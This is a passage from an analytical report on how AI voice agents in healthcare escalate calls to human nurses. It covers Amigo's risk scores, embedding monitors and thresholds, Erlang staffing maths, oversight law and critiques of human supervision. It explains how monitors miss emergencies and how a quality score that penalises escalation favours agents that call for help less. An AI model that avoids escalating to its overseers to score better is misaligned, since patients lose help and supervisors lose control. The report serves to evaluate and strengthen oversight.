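Amigo's documentation only partly covers what happens when nobody arrives. In Amigo's May account, when a safety rule fired, the platform checked whether an operator was available, and if none was, the agent carried on cautiously. That covers a shift with no operators, but not a nurse who is marked as online when she has gone to fetch a chart or has no mobile signal. The platform would count her as available, and the agent would stop talking and wait for her.

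How long the agent would wait is unclear. In the escalation diagram in Amigo's May guide, an unanswered request ended only when the call ended. Neither that guide nor Amigo's June description of hard escalation included a time limit after which the agent would speak again.

Amigo described the suspended agent on the same page as the timer that hangs up on a silent caller after about 70 seconds, but didn't explain how they interacted. If the timer kept running during a hard escalation, it could have disconnected a patient who was quietly waiting for the promised human. If Amigo paused it, the silence could have lasted until the patient gave up.

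Hard escalation no longer appears in the September documentation, so a silent wait is no longer a documented default. A smaller version of the problem remains because the agent resumes after a takeover only once the operator leaves, and Amigo doesn't specify whether losing phone signal counts as leaving.

Any system that silences its agent needs a short timer that doesn't depend on the operator. If no human has spoken after, say, 15 seconds, the agent could play a recorded message that a clinician wrote: "I'm still trying to reach a nurse. If you are in danger now, call 911." A fixed recording also keeps the agent from improvising, which is the purpose of silencing it.

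### How many operators it takes

A clinic can estimate how often callers will find every operator busy. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang published the formulas for telephone exchanges in 1917, and call centres still use them.

The offered load is the number of escalations per hour multiplied by the average time, in hours, that each one occupies an operator. Twelve escalations an hour at 10 minutes each make a load of 12 × 10/60 = 2, which means that two operators would be busy on average if every escalation were answered immediately. The 10 minutes has to include everything that keeps an operator from the next call, such as reading the transcript, listening in and writing notes. False alarms add to the load too.

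If callers go straight to the fallback when nobody is free, Erlang B gives the share who do so. With *a* for the load and *n* for the number of operators:

B = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a²÷2! + … + aⁿ÷n!)

For a load of 2 and three operators, this is 1.33 ÷ 6.33, or about 21%.

If callers wait instead, Erlang C gives the share who have to:

C = B ÷ [1 − (a ÷ n) × (1 − B)]

For the same three operators it comes to about 44%. This is higher than 21% because waiting callers stay on the line and then occupy operators whom later callers need. Among callers who have to wait, the average wait is the handling time divided by (n − a).

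| Operators | Callers who must wait (Erlang C) | Average wait for those callers | Still waiting after 70 seconds | Callers sent to the fallback if there is no queue (Erlang B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Queue keeps growing | No limit | Nearly all, eventually | 40% |
| 3 | 44% | 10 minutes | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | 17% | 5 minutes | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 4% | 4% |

Two operators have no slack when the load is 2. Calls arrive unevenly, and operators can't use idle minutes to handle later calls, so the backlog keeps returning. With four operators, each is busy only half the time, yet over a ten-hour day with 120 escalations and no queue, about 11 callers would still reach the fallback. Getting that share below 1% takes seven operators.

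Amigo argued in June that its product lets a clinic replace staff on every line with a small team that handles the calls needing human judgement. The saving may well be real, but a small team is more likely to have no one free when a call needs a person. By September, Amigo was warning customers not to assume that automation removes the need to staff their escalation paths.

Both formulas assume that escalations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that operators are interchangeable and stay at their posts. Erlang B also assumes that callers sent to the fallback don't call again. Erlang C assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, which varies widely around its average, and that callers wait until an operator is free. The waits in the table are for callers served in order of arrival. Ranking callers by urgency, as Amigo does, changes who waits longest but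 not how many nurses are available.

An extension called Erlang A accounts for patients who hang up. If patients in this example would wait five minutes on average before giving up, about 14% would hang up with three operators, 5% with four and 2% with five. With three operators, the share of patients who have to wait at all would fall from 44% to 29%, because operators would have fewer calls to answer. Waiting figures can therefore improve because patients are hanging up.

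### Bursts, nights and outages

Escalations don't arrive at a steady rate, and clinics often cause the bursts themselves. An AI agent that phones patients can start hundreds of calls at nine in the morning, and the ones that run into trouble reach the operators at about the same time. Suppose that four operators receive 6 escalations in one hour and 18 in the next. The average is still 12 an hour, but applying the formula to each hour separately shows that about 39% of escalated calls have to wait, compared with 17% at a steady rate. Nearly all of the calls that wait come in the busy hour.

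Callbacks can add to the morning's workload. In Amigo's May version, a callback that fell due outside the permitted hours waited for the next window, so a whole night's requests could become due when the clinic opened. The clinic can at least control its outgoing calls, spreading them through the day and starting fewer when its nurses are busy, which costs much less than hiring another nurse.

At night there are fewer calls, but escalated callers are more likely to find no nurse free. A single nurse who receives two escalations an hour, again at 10 minutes each, is busy only a third of the time, much less than her daytime colleagues. Yet a third of her callers have to wait, and those who do wait 15 minutes on average. Without a queue, a quarter of her callers would go to the fallback, as would everyone who called during her breaks.

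Sharing operators between clinics reduces the share of callers who have to wait. If two clinics each had a load of 1 and two operators, 33% of callers would wait, compared with 17% if the clinics combined their four operators. However, the operators would need to know both clinics' procedures, and a nurse who has to look up where to send an eye patient takes longer over each call, which reduces the benefit.

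The formulas are least accurate during a shared outage, because the calls are no longer independent. If the appointment system goes down, every agent that was about to make a booking gets stuck at the same moment. If 30 calls escalate at once to four operators, four callers get help immediately and the last of the other 26 waits a little over an hour, even if nobody else calls. A fifth operator would cut that to 50 minutes. No affordable number of staff solves this, so the clinic needs a plan for outages, such as stopping all outgoing calls and playing incoming callers a recorded message with a number for urgent symptoms.

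An outage can also affect the software that is supposed to bring a human into the call. If the component that steers the conversation through the clinic's programmed steps became unavailable, Amigo's May version kept the agent talking from a fixed set of instructions, which prevents dead air. But those steps could also trigger transfers to a human, and Amigo didn't explain whether transfers would still work. A clinic whose operators join by telephone should also ask what happens if the phone network fails for the operators but not for the patients, because the agent would then keep talking to patients with no operator able to join.

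### Counting the callers nobody reached

The formulas require real data, but average response time, the most obvious figure on an operator dashboard, can mislead because it can leave out calls that nobody answered. In Amigo's May event log, the platform recorded a response time only when an operator connected to the call. If operators joined 80 of 100 escalated calls after an average of 30 seconds, and the other 20 patients hung up, the average response time would be 30 seconds. It would still be 30 seconds if 40 patients hung up and operators joined the other 60 calls after the same average wait.

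A clinic should therefore calculate the share of the system's escalation requests that a human answered, separately for each hour of the day, because the overall rate can look good even if few requests are answered at night. By July, Amigo was storing the time of each request with the call, so a clinic could work out how long patients had stayed on the line when no one answered.

Callbacks should likewise be measured by the share of promised callbacks in which a clinician spoke to the patient before the deadline. Scheduling a task or dialling the number does not count. Amigo recommends using fallback outcomes to decide on staffing. The most important outcome is whether the woman with the flashes had her eye examined, and somebody at the clinic has to phone her to find out, because a dashboard cannot show it.

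## Three views of what human supervision can achieve

People disagree about how likely a nurse is to help when she joins a call. Lawmakers and nurses' organisations want a person who can watch the system and stop it. Several researchers, one of them writing in 1983, argue that such a person often gives false assurance. The companies that build the agents want software to check every call and people to handle the exceptions.

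### A person who can watch and stop the agent

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the systems it classes as high-risk to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under *Article 14* (the European Commission's online copy, as amended in July 2026), these people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state".

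The article directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. Those risks are the best argument for oversight, because no maker can anticipate every patient. Perhaps nobody tested the agent on a woman who blames her flashes on tiredness, but a nurse who hears her can stop the agent without first proving that the software is faulty.

Article 14 also names automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines, and requires makers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. This duty is modest, because a person can know about a bias and still act on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that the stop button works and that the nurses attended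 their training, but would need an experiment to find out whether the nurses would catch the remark about flashes.

It is also unclear what counts as a safe state on a phone call. An industrial robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but silencing an agent can leave a patient without help. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it sets no response time and no limit on how many calls one person may oversee.

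Nurses' organisations want a human in charge for professional reasons. The American Nurses Association treats AI as supplementing, not replacing, a nurse's knowledge and skill, and holds nurses accountable for their decisions even when they use it (*The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, 2022 position statement). National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, goes further. In its bill of rights on AI for nurses and patients, it claims a right to person-to-person nursing care and a right for nurses to exercise their own judgement, and wants developers to show that a system is safe before hospitals use it.

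The union has jobs to protect and the vendors have products to sell, but the union's point about judgement doesn't depend on its interest in jobs. A nurse may ask one more question because a patient hesitated before saying "no", even though no protocol told her to. Having a nurse watch twenty AI calls on a screen would hardly satisfy the union, because she would be supervising software instead of looking after patients.

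### Which calls the laws cover

A call system can be high-risk under the AI Act if it classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or triages emergency patients. Annex III of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, lists these uses. A system can also be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples of the emergency uses. The table combines these examples with the rule for devices.

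| System | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency (112) calls by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot that triages people in a mental health crisis | Yes | 2 August 2028 if it is a medical device needing outside assessment, otherwise 2 December 2027 |
| Symptom or follow-up agent that is a medical device needing outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
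| Software that only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not as an emergency system | – |
| Appointment scheduling | Not as an emergency system | – |

An appointment agent stays outside the emergency category even if a caller mentions chest pain, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A European version of Duke's cancer triage line would be harder to classify. The draft bases its idea of an emergency call on the rules for 112 centres, and a cancer clinic's phone line is not a 112 centre. The line might still count as emergency patient triage, or its software as a medical device. The cataract agent, if sold in the EU, would probably be high-risk only as a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment.

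A maker still has these duties if it adds a human supervisor. The European Commission explains that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system matches a use on the list. One of its examples is software that spots life-threatening emergencies among waiting calls and alerts a human call-taker. The software is high-risk even though the human decides which call to take first. A maker can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but it has to show that the tasks are that limited.

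None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 to the dates in the table. Those dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption may not last long for a product that its maker rewrites every few months, as Amigo did this year.

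The same law could also weaken Article 14 for medical devices. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which parts of the AI Act's requirements need not apply because device law already protects patients at least as well. It is not yet clear how much of Article 14 a medical voice agent will have to meet. Since August 2026, however, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

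Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI produced a communication about their health, and how to contact a human. On a phone call, they must give the AI notice at both the start and the end. The law exempts appointments, billing and other clerical matters, as well as any communication that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The exemption for reviewed communications hardly fits a live call, because nobody reads the agent's sentences before it speaks them.

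AB 3030 gives the patient a way to reach a human, but she has to know that she needs one. The woman who blames her flashes on tiredness has no reason to ask for a nurse. The law doesn't require anyone to listen to the call, or a human to be available immediately.

### Supervision as false assurance

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on a human monitor in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that engineers automate tasks because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the tasks they can't automate and to watch for failures. She doubted that even a motivated person could watch for long when almost nothing happens.

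Bainbridge's other arguments apply even to an operator who stays alert. People lose skills they rarely use, so an operator who steps in only when the machine fails is out of practice just when the situation is abnormal. The operator also needs time to work out what has been going on. And if the engineers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

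A nurse on the cataract line who no longer makes routine follow-up calls would gradually lose her sense of what an ordinary answer sounds like. She would mostly hear calls that had triggered an alert, and would have to judge them without the hundreds of normal calls she used to compare them with.

Bainbridge wanted to keep the operator, and proposed regular hands-on work, simulator training, alarms for rare faults, and machines that fail obviously, so that operators notice problems before it is too late. She also said that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice. A clinic could follow her advice by having its nurses make some follow-up calls themselves every week and rehearse takeovers on simulated patients. This would use some of the staff time that the agent was supposed to save.

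In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, promising human oversight makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, because officials and vendors can point to the person in charge instead of defending the software. The economist Johannes Walter made a similar complaint in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and conclude that they needn't worry about the AI any more.

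Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process. Private clinics have no electorate, but the requirement for evidence could easily apply to them. A clinic could not rely on the claim that "a nurse can take over at any time" until it had tested how often nurses take over when they should.

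Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) looks at what happens to human supervisors after an accident. It argues that the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as part of a car collapses to protect the people inside. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread the state of a valve because an indicator light showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not that it had closed.

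A nurse who joins an AI call is badly exposed to this. Suppose she opens the cataract call, reads a transcript that has lost the word "flashes", hears nothing worrying and leaves. Amigo's audit log would show her name and the time she joined, but it would not show the alert that the software should have raised earlier. Elish's paper diagnoses the problem more than it proposes reforms, but it implies that responsibility should follow control. A clinic that gives a nurse thirty seconds and a faulty transcript should not treat her as though she had conducted the interview, and its contract with the vendor should state who is responsible for a missed alert.

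### Software that watches, people who handle exceptions

The vendors' best argument starts from the same human weaknesses. If people can't concentrate on hundreds of uneventful calls, vendors argue, software should monitor them instead, because it can examine every turn of every conversation equally well at any hour.

Mukherjee and colleagues, who build Hippocratic AI's agents, apply this to the language model too, since a single model, however capable, is a single point of failure. They support the model that talks to the patient with more than thirty supervisor models, which have narrower jobs such as identifying medications, spotting overdoses, checking lab results and deciding whether to escalate. Some guide the main model while it talks, and others, which take longer, make it pause for a check before a sensitive action.

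A checker can help a patient without any operator. If it detects that the agent has accepted a vague answer, it can have the agent ask again and continue the call. Hippocratic AI also limits what its agents attempt. It says they do not handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider unnecessary transfers dangerous because they can overwhelm the human team. They report that the share of calls needing an immediate transfer fell by nearly four-fifths between June and August 2025. Fewer transfers leave nurses more time for each patient, but only if the transfers that stopped were unnecessary.

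The argument from redundancy also depends on the checkers making different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss one problem in ten. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss only one in a hundred. But if the speech recogniser loses the word "flashes" in five calls out of a hundred, every checker that reads the transcript will miss it in those calls, whether there are two checkers or thirty. These numbers are invented, but the company traces many apparent errors of reasoning to misheard speech.

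Amigo's version of the argument rests on its small operator team. In June, Amigo had software decide which calls needed that team. The software calculated a risk score at every turn, based 40% on the caller's emotion, 30% on whether the agent was stuck in a loop and 30% on whether the call was running long. Someone furious about a bill could score highly, while a calm woman on a short, smooth call would score close to zero whatever she had said about her eyes. Her safety therefore depended on separate rules that looked for dangerous content.

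Both the score and the separate rules were gone by September. Amigo's *Healthcare Contact Center* warns that the safety instructions a clinic writes into the agent are not an independent clinical triage service. This arrangement is much weaker than Hippocratic AI's because the same model that misinterprets a patient also determines whether to call for help.

### Where the views part

When help depends on an alert, four things have to happen. The system raises an alert, an operator is free, the operator recognises the problem, and she acts in time. The chance that the operator prevents harm is the product of the four chances, each calculated only for the calls that got through the previous steps:

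P(harm prevented) = P(alert) × P(operator free, given an alert) × P(problem recognised, given both) × P(action in time, given all three)

In this invented example, 100 patients each have a problem that a nurse could solve during the call.

| Step | Invented chance | Patients lost at this step | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system raises an alert | 0.90 | 10 | 90 |
| An operator is free | 0.85 | 13.5 | 76.5 |
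| The operator recognises the problem | 0.80 | 15.3 | 61.2 |
| The operator acts in time | 0.90 | 6.1 | 55.1 |

The product, 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90, is about 0.55. Nearly half the patients therefore get no help from the operator, even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. The overall success rate cannot exceed that of the weakest step. With a recognition rate of 80%, 20 of every 100 patients would go without help even if alerts were flawless, staff unlimited and action instant.

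Article 14 and the nurses' organisations focus mostly on the last two steps, which depend on a person having the knowledge and authority to intervene. The vendors work mainly on the alert. In this example, a perfect alert would raise the total only from 55% to 61%, so better detection cannot make up for weaknesses in the other steps. The vendors can fairly reply that some problems don't need all four steps, because a checker can correct the agent directly.

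Bainbridge's argument is harder for everyone to deal with, because it implies that the steps affect one another. As the agent improves, its operators get less practice and may become less likely to recognise a problem. More sensitive alerts can also make later steps less reliable. Suppose the clinic in the example raises its alert rate from 90% to 97%, but the extra false alarms keep operators busy and make them quicker to dismiss a warning. If the chance that an operator is free and the chance that she recognises the problem both drop to 75%, the total falls to 0.97 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 49%, and the clinic helps fewer patients despite its more sensitive alerts.

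Other ways of getting help to patients require separate calculations. Listen mode, for example, skips the first step, and a good fallback can help some of the patients who found no operator free. If the fallback helped half of the 13.5 such patients in the table, the total would rise to about 62%.

To meet Green's demand for evidence, the clinic would have to replace the invented figures with its own before launch. It could have actors with scripted symptoms call in among the real patients, keep the nurses on their normal workload, and count how many actors got the right help in time. It would also need to record where each failure occurred, because adding a nurse to the rota would not help a patient whose call never raised an alert.

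## Does the AI ask for help when it should?

Unless an operator is already listening, a patient reaches a human only if something triggers an escalation. In the spring of 2026, Amigo documented its triggers in enough detail to test them against the case of the woman with the flashes, and her call would probably not have set off most of them.

### Requests, rules and doubt

The simplest trigger is a caller's request for a person. Amigo promised in June that its agent would not "argue or deflect" in response. An explicit request is hard to misread, so this trigger should cause few false alarms, but it relies on the patient knowing that she needs help.

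A clinic can also write rules for the agent. On Amigo's platform these go into a "context graph", a map of the conversation's stages with a goal, tools and exit conditions for each. Amigo advised customers in September to base escalation rules on observable situations, such as "Escalate if the patient reports any flashing lights, however mild". A rule like "escalate if the symptoms seem serious" leaves the clinical judgement to the model. Exit conditions may matter just as much. If the agent needs a clear yes or no before moving on from the question about flashes, then "a little in the evenings" should at least prompt a second question. However, the same language model interprets the answer and applies the rule, so if it attributes the flashes to tiredness, it may not apply the rule at all.

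Low confidence was another trigger for asking for help. In April, Amigo described an agent that continuously estimated how well it understood the call. At high confidence, the agent acted freely. At moderate confidence, it hedged and asked the caller to confirm details. At low confidence, it said it was unsure and called an operator. It would not book or cancel an appointment below moderate confidence.

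This trigger is unlikely to catch a misjudged symptom, because "I think I'm just tired" is a clear sentence and the agent may have high confidence in its understanding of it. Neither the April nor the May description explains how the platform calculated the estimate.

### A risk score that ignores symptoms

Amigo didn't leave everything to the agent. The platform also had the risk score mentioned earlier, which combined the caller's emotion (E), repetition in the conversation (L) and the length of the call (D). If each of these runs from 0 to 1, the score is:

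R = 0.4E + 0.3L + 0.3D

According to Amigo's *Risk Scoring and Silence Management*, a page from March, the emotion part of the risk score rose when the caller's mood got worse or when the caller sounded negative and agitated, kept interrupting, or gave several short answers in a row. The repetition part measured how often the agent had returned to the same stage of the conversation. The length part began to count once the call had passed its expected duration, five minutes by default.

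A very upset caller whose call has run slightly over its expected length might have E at 0.9, L at 0.2 and D at 0.1. Her score would be 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.45. The platform sorted scores into four levels (normal, monitor, alert and escalate), but the page gives no cut-offs, and clinics could set their own, so it is impossible to tell whether a score of 0.45 would have brought in a nurse.

A man who phones to move an appointment and calmly mentions in the first minute that his chest hurts would score 0.02, with E at 0.05 and the other two at zero.

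A clinic could lower the cut-offs for risky stages of a call, such as checking medications, but that wouldn't help him much. A healthy cataract patient who answers "no" to five questions in a row could easily score higher than he does, because short answers count towards the emotion part of the score. Any cut-off low enough to catch him would then catch her too.

The score helps find callers who are angry or stuck, but the platform needed something else to examine what patients were saying. Amigo wrote in May that the score also included the results of its clinical checks, but on the same page the three weights for emotion, repetition and length already add up to 100%.

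### Comparing the caller's words with a list of dangers

Amigo's separate content monitor used embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the caller's words become the list *u* and a stored description of a danger becomes the list *v*, the software can measure how closely the two point in the same direction:

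similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A result of 1 means the same direction, and a result near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other. This lets the software catch a patient who says "everyone would manage fine without me", even though that sentence has none of the words a keyword search would look for.

According to Amigo's developer guide from May, its software always checked for five dangers: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, a bad reaction to a drug, and warning signs after discharge. Clinics could add their own. The software compared every caller turn with the list in under a millisecond. If the similarity passed a threshold, a second AI model, the "judge", read the words in context. The judge could interrupt the agent and escalate at once, escalate after the current turn, log the event, or ignore it.

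Amigo's *Monitoring and Alerting* recommended starting with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85. It warned that at 0.70 the monitor would react to loosely related remarks and operators would "learn to ignore alerts", while at 0.95 the monitor would miss paraphrases. But according to the developer guide, any similarity of 0.85 or more triggered an escalation without the judge, so that the monitor would still work if the judge was unavailable. A clinic that started at 0.85 would therefore have sent the judge nothing to review. Amigo also claimed that only flags confirmed by the judge led to action, which contradicts the guide.

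A bigger problem is that the first stage may miss a symptom that a patient confirms without naming. When the agent asked the woman about flashes, she answered, "Well, a little in the evenings, but I think I'm just tired." If the software compared only her own words with the list, as the guide's diagram suggests, her answer would have looked like a remark about sleep, and a plain "yes" would have been even harder to match. The judge could have interpreted her answer in context, but it received only what the first stage passed on.

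A second stage like this can remove false alarms but can't recover an emergency that the first stage missed. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of emergencies and 20% of harmless calls, and the judge then confirms 95% of the flagged emergencies and 25% of the flagged harmless calls. Together, the two stages catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of emergencies and raise a false alarm on 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, of harmless calls. With these invented rates, the judge removes three-quarters of the false alarms but also rejects 5% of the flagged emergencies.

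### Small signs that add up

Some patients never say a sentence that is alarming on its own. Amigo's platform therefore had another check, called triage, which rated every turn from 0 (no concern) to 3 (escalate immediately), taking the last ten turns into account. Those turns would at least have included the question about flashes as well as the answer.

The check came with templates for suicide risk, domestic violence and drug reactions, all switched off by default. A clinic that wanted it to recognise a detaching retina would have had to write its own template. The check ran alongside the agent, and if it took too long, the agent replied without waiting for it.

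Low ratings could also accumulate. By default, according to Amigo's *Safety & Monitoring*, two ratings of at least 1 within ten turns were enough for action. Amigo's example was a patient who says she is "tired of dealing with everything", then "I just want it to be over", and then falls silent. Amigo's descriptions of that action differ. In the diagram on that page, from late April, the platform logs the event and notifies someone. In the account from early May, it treats the accumulated concern like a rating of 3 and escalates immediately. Meanwhile, the patient's silence would have started the separate timer that hangs up on silent callers.

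Accumulation makes false alarms more likely too. Suppose one harmless turn in 20 sounds slightly worrying to the software, and that these misreadings are independent of one another. The chance of two or more in a ten-turn stretch is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.09

About 9% of harmless ten-turn stretches would set it off, and a long call contains many such stretches. If the software misread only one turn in 50, the figure would be under 2%.

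Infinitus sells something similar. Its *Introducing Clinical Escalations* describes a "background observer" that updates an estimate of clinical risk on every turn, whatever the patient is calling about. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system can start a warm transfer, tell the patient to call 911 or put her in a queue for a nurse. Monitoring every kind of call is the right idea. Amigo let clinics switch off the monitor and the triage check on non-clinical lines, leaving only the risk score on. The risk score was the only one of the three sure to miss the man with chest pain, who was calling to move an appointment.

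By September, Amigo no longer described a separate monitor or triage service, which left clinics to rely on the agent's own instructions.

In late July, Amigo's *Call Intelligence* still listed a composite risk score and safety rule matches among the data the platform collected on each call. It also described a quality score that starts at 100 and loses points for delays, interruptions, failed tools and escalations. An agent therefore loses points for fetching a nurse, but not for accepting "I'm just tired" and moving smoothly on to the next question. A clinic that used this score to choose between versions of its agent would tend to pick the one that asks for help less often.

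### Rare emergencies make most alerts false

Suppose a clinic gets 10,000 calls, of which 50 are true emergencies, and uses an alert with the combined rates from the two-stage example, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The alert catches 45 of the emergencies and misses 5. It also goes off on 5% of the 9,950 non-emergency calls, which makes about 498 false alarms. Of the 543 alerts, 8% are real, so a nurse answers about 11 false alarms for every real one.

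Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The rows below are invented settings for the same 10,000 calls:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 49 | 1 | 995 | 5% |
| 90% | 95% | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| 80% | 99% | 40 | 10 | about 100 | 29% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |

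The last row would feel best to the nurses, because most of their alerts would be worth answering. It also misses 20 patients.

Amigo's advice on tuning pushed clinics in that direction. In May, Amigo told them to review a week of alerts and, if operators had dismissed more than 30%, to raise the threshold by 0.02 or 0.03 at a time. In the second row, operators who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 92%. To get dismissals down to 30% while still catching 45 emergencies, there could be only about 19 false alarms, which requires a specificity of 99.8%. A clinic that could adjust only the threshold would keep raising it and would miss more emergencies each time.

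Amigo also told clinics to spot-check calls that had raised no alert, which is the only way to find missed emergencies. But only 5 of about 9,460 such calls were missed emergencies, so a random check of 200 would have roughly a 10% chance of including one. Clinics would do better to check the calls where a miss is most likely, such as those where a patient gave a vague answer to a question about a warning sign.

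Hospitals have had this problem for years because bedside monitors sound alarms all day, most of which need no response. Staff react more slowly or stop reacting, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds. About 89% of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms it examined were false. That is close to the 92% in the example, although the monitored patients were very sick.

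*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) used video to observe 36 nurses through 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, called for no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so busier shifts may explain some of the delay.

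A nurse on a call line gets a transcript with each alert, which gives her more information than an alarm sound when she has to dismiss a false alarm. There are also far fewer alerts than in an intensive care unit, at 543 in 10,000 calls. But she has to decide from text, without being able to look at the patient as a bedside nurse can. If the transcript is missing the important word, a real alert will look just like a false one.

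### What Hippocratic AI reports

Mukherjee and colleagues at Hippocratic AI give error rates for "human escalation" in three systems. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that many voice agents have used, had an error rate of 15.0%. The company's main model had an error rate of 7.4% on its own and 0.07% with its full set of supervisor models. The last two figures matter most because the main model is the same in both. If those figures hold up, the supervisor models removed about 99% of the errors.

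The paper says its clinical error rates come from retrospective audits of live patient calls, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4o was scored on calls that Hippocratic AI's own system presumably conducted. Its sections on safety and evaluation also leave out how many calls the auditors checked for escalation errors, how many of those calls involved a true emergency, and how many of the errors were failures to transfer a patient who needed it rather than unnecessary transfers.

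Without those numbers, the 0.07% error rate could mean different things. In August 2025, the company escalated 0.77% of connected calls, including 0.26% that needed an immediate transfer. The rest needed human review within 24 hours. If the error rate is also a share of all connected calls, 100,000 calls would include 770 escalations and 70 errors. The system would have missed no one if all 70 errors were unnecessary escalations. But if they were all patients it should have escalated and didn't, and every actual escalation was justified, it missed 70 of the 840 patients who needed a human, or 8%.

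The same assumption makes GPT-4o's result look odd. A 15% error rate would mean errors on 15,000 calls, but at most about 840 patients needed a human, so nearly all the errors would have been needless escalations. That is possible, but the auditors may instead have used a set of calls with many more emergencies than usual. In that case, none of the three rates can be compared with the escalation rate.

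Hippocratic AI was more open about a less dangerous task, filling in forms. Human experts rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of all calls. In one period in late 2025, they had to correct 0.117% of fields, and 0.58% of calls contained at least one corrected field. The error rate was therefore about five times as high per call as per field. An equivalent audit of whether the AI escalates when it should would be much more useful than a more precise error rate for forms.

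Before launch, the company had 6,527 American clinicians, nearly all nurses, conduct 306,965 test conversations with the system and flag anything unsafe. The company's own nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians settled the difficult ones. Correct advice rose from about 80% in early testing to 99.58% in the final version. But these figures cover advice in general, not escalation specifically. Reviewers also saw only what a clinician had flagged, so a mistake the clinician didn't notice counted as correct advice.

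Mukherjee and colleagues class all the escalation errors as causing no harm. They also report that overall escalations fell from 3.4% of calls in June 2025 to 0.77% in August, and they credit specialist models that ask follow-up questions. Mukherjee (2025) describes the same step in *Polaris 4*. When a patient mentions a symptom or sounds distressed, the system asks a series of clinical questions before it decides whether to continue or transfer her to a nurse. The woman with the flashes needs these questions, and asking them is better than sending every vague answer to a human. He also writes that escalations now happen only when a patient "truly needs clinician attention immediately", but by the count in Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, about two-thirds of escalated calls didn't need an immediate transfer.

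Only an audit of the calls that the system did not escalate could show whether it had also begun to miss more patients, and the audit would have to be large because such misses are rare.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have tested a different product, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public. Like a voice agent on a healthcare call, it has to assess how urgently a person needs care, but it communicates in text and has no nurse to call. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the work as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

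In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and gender. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

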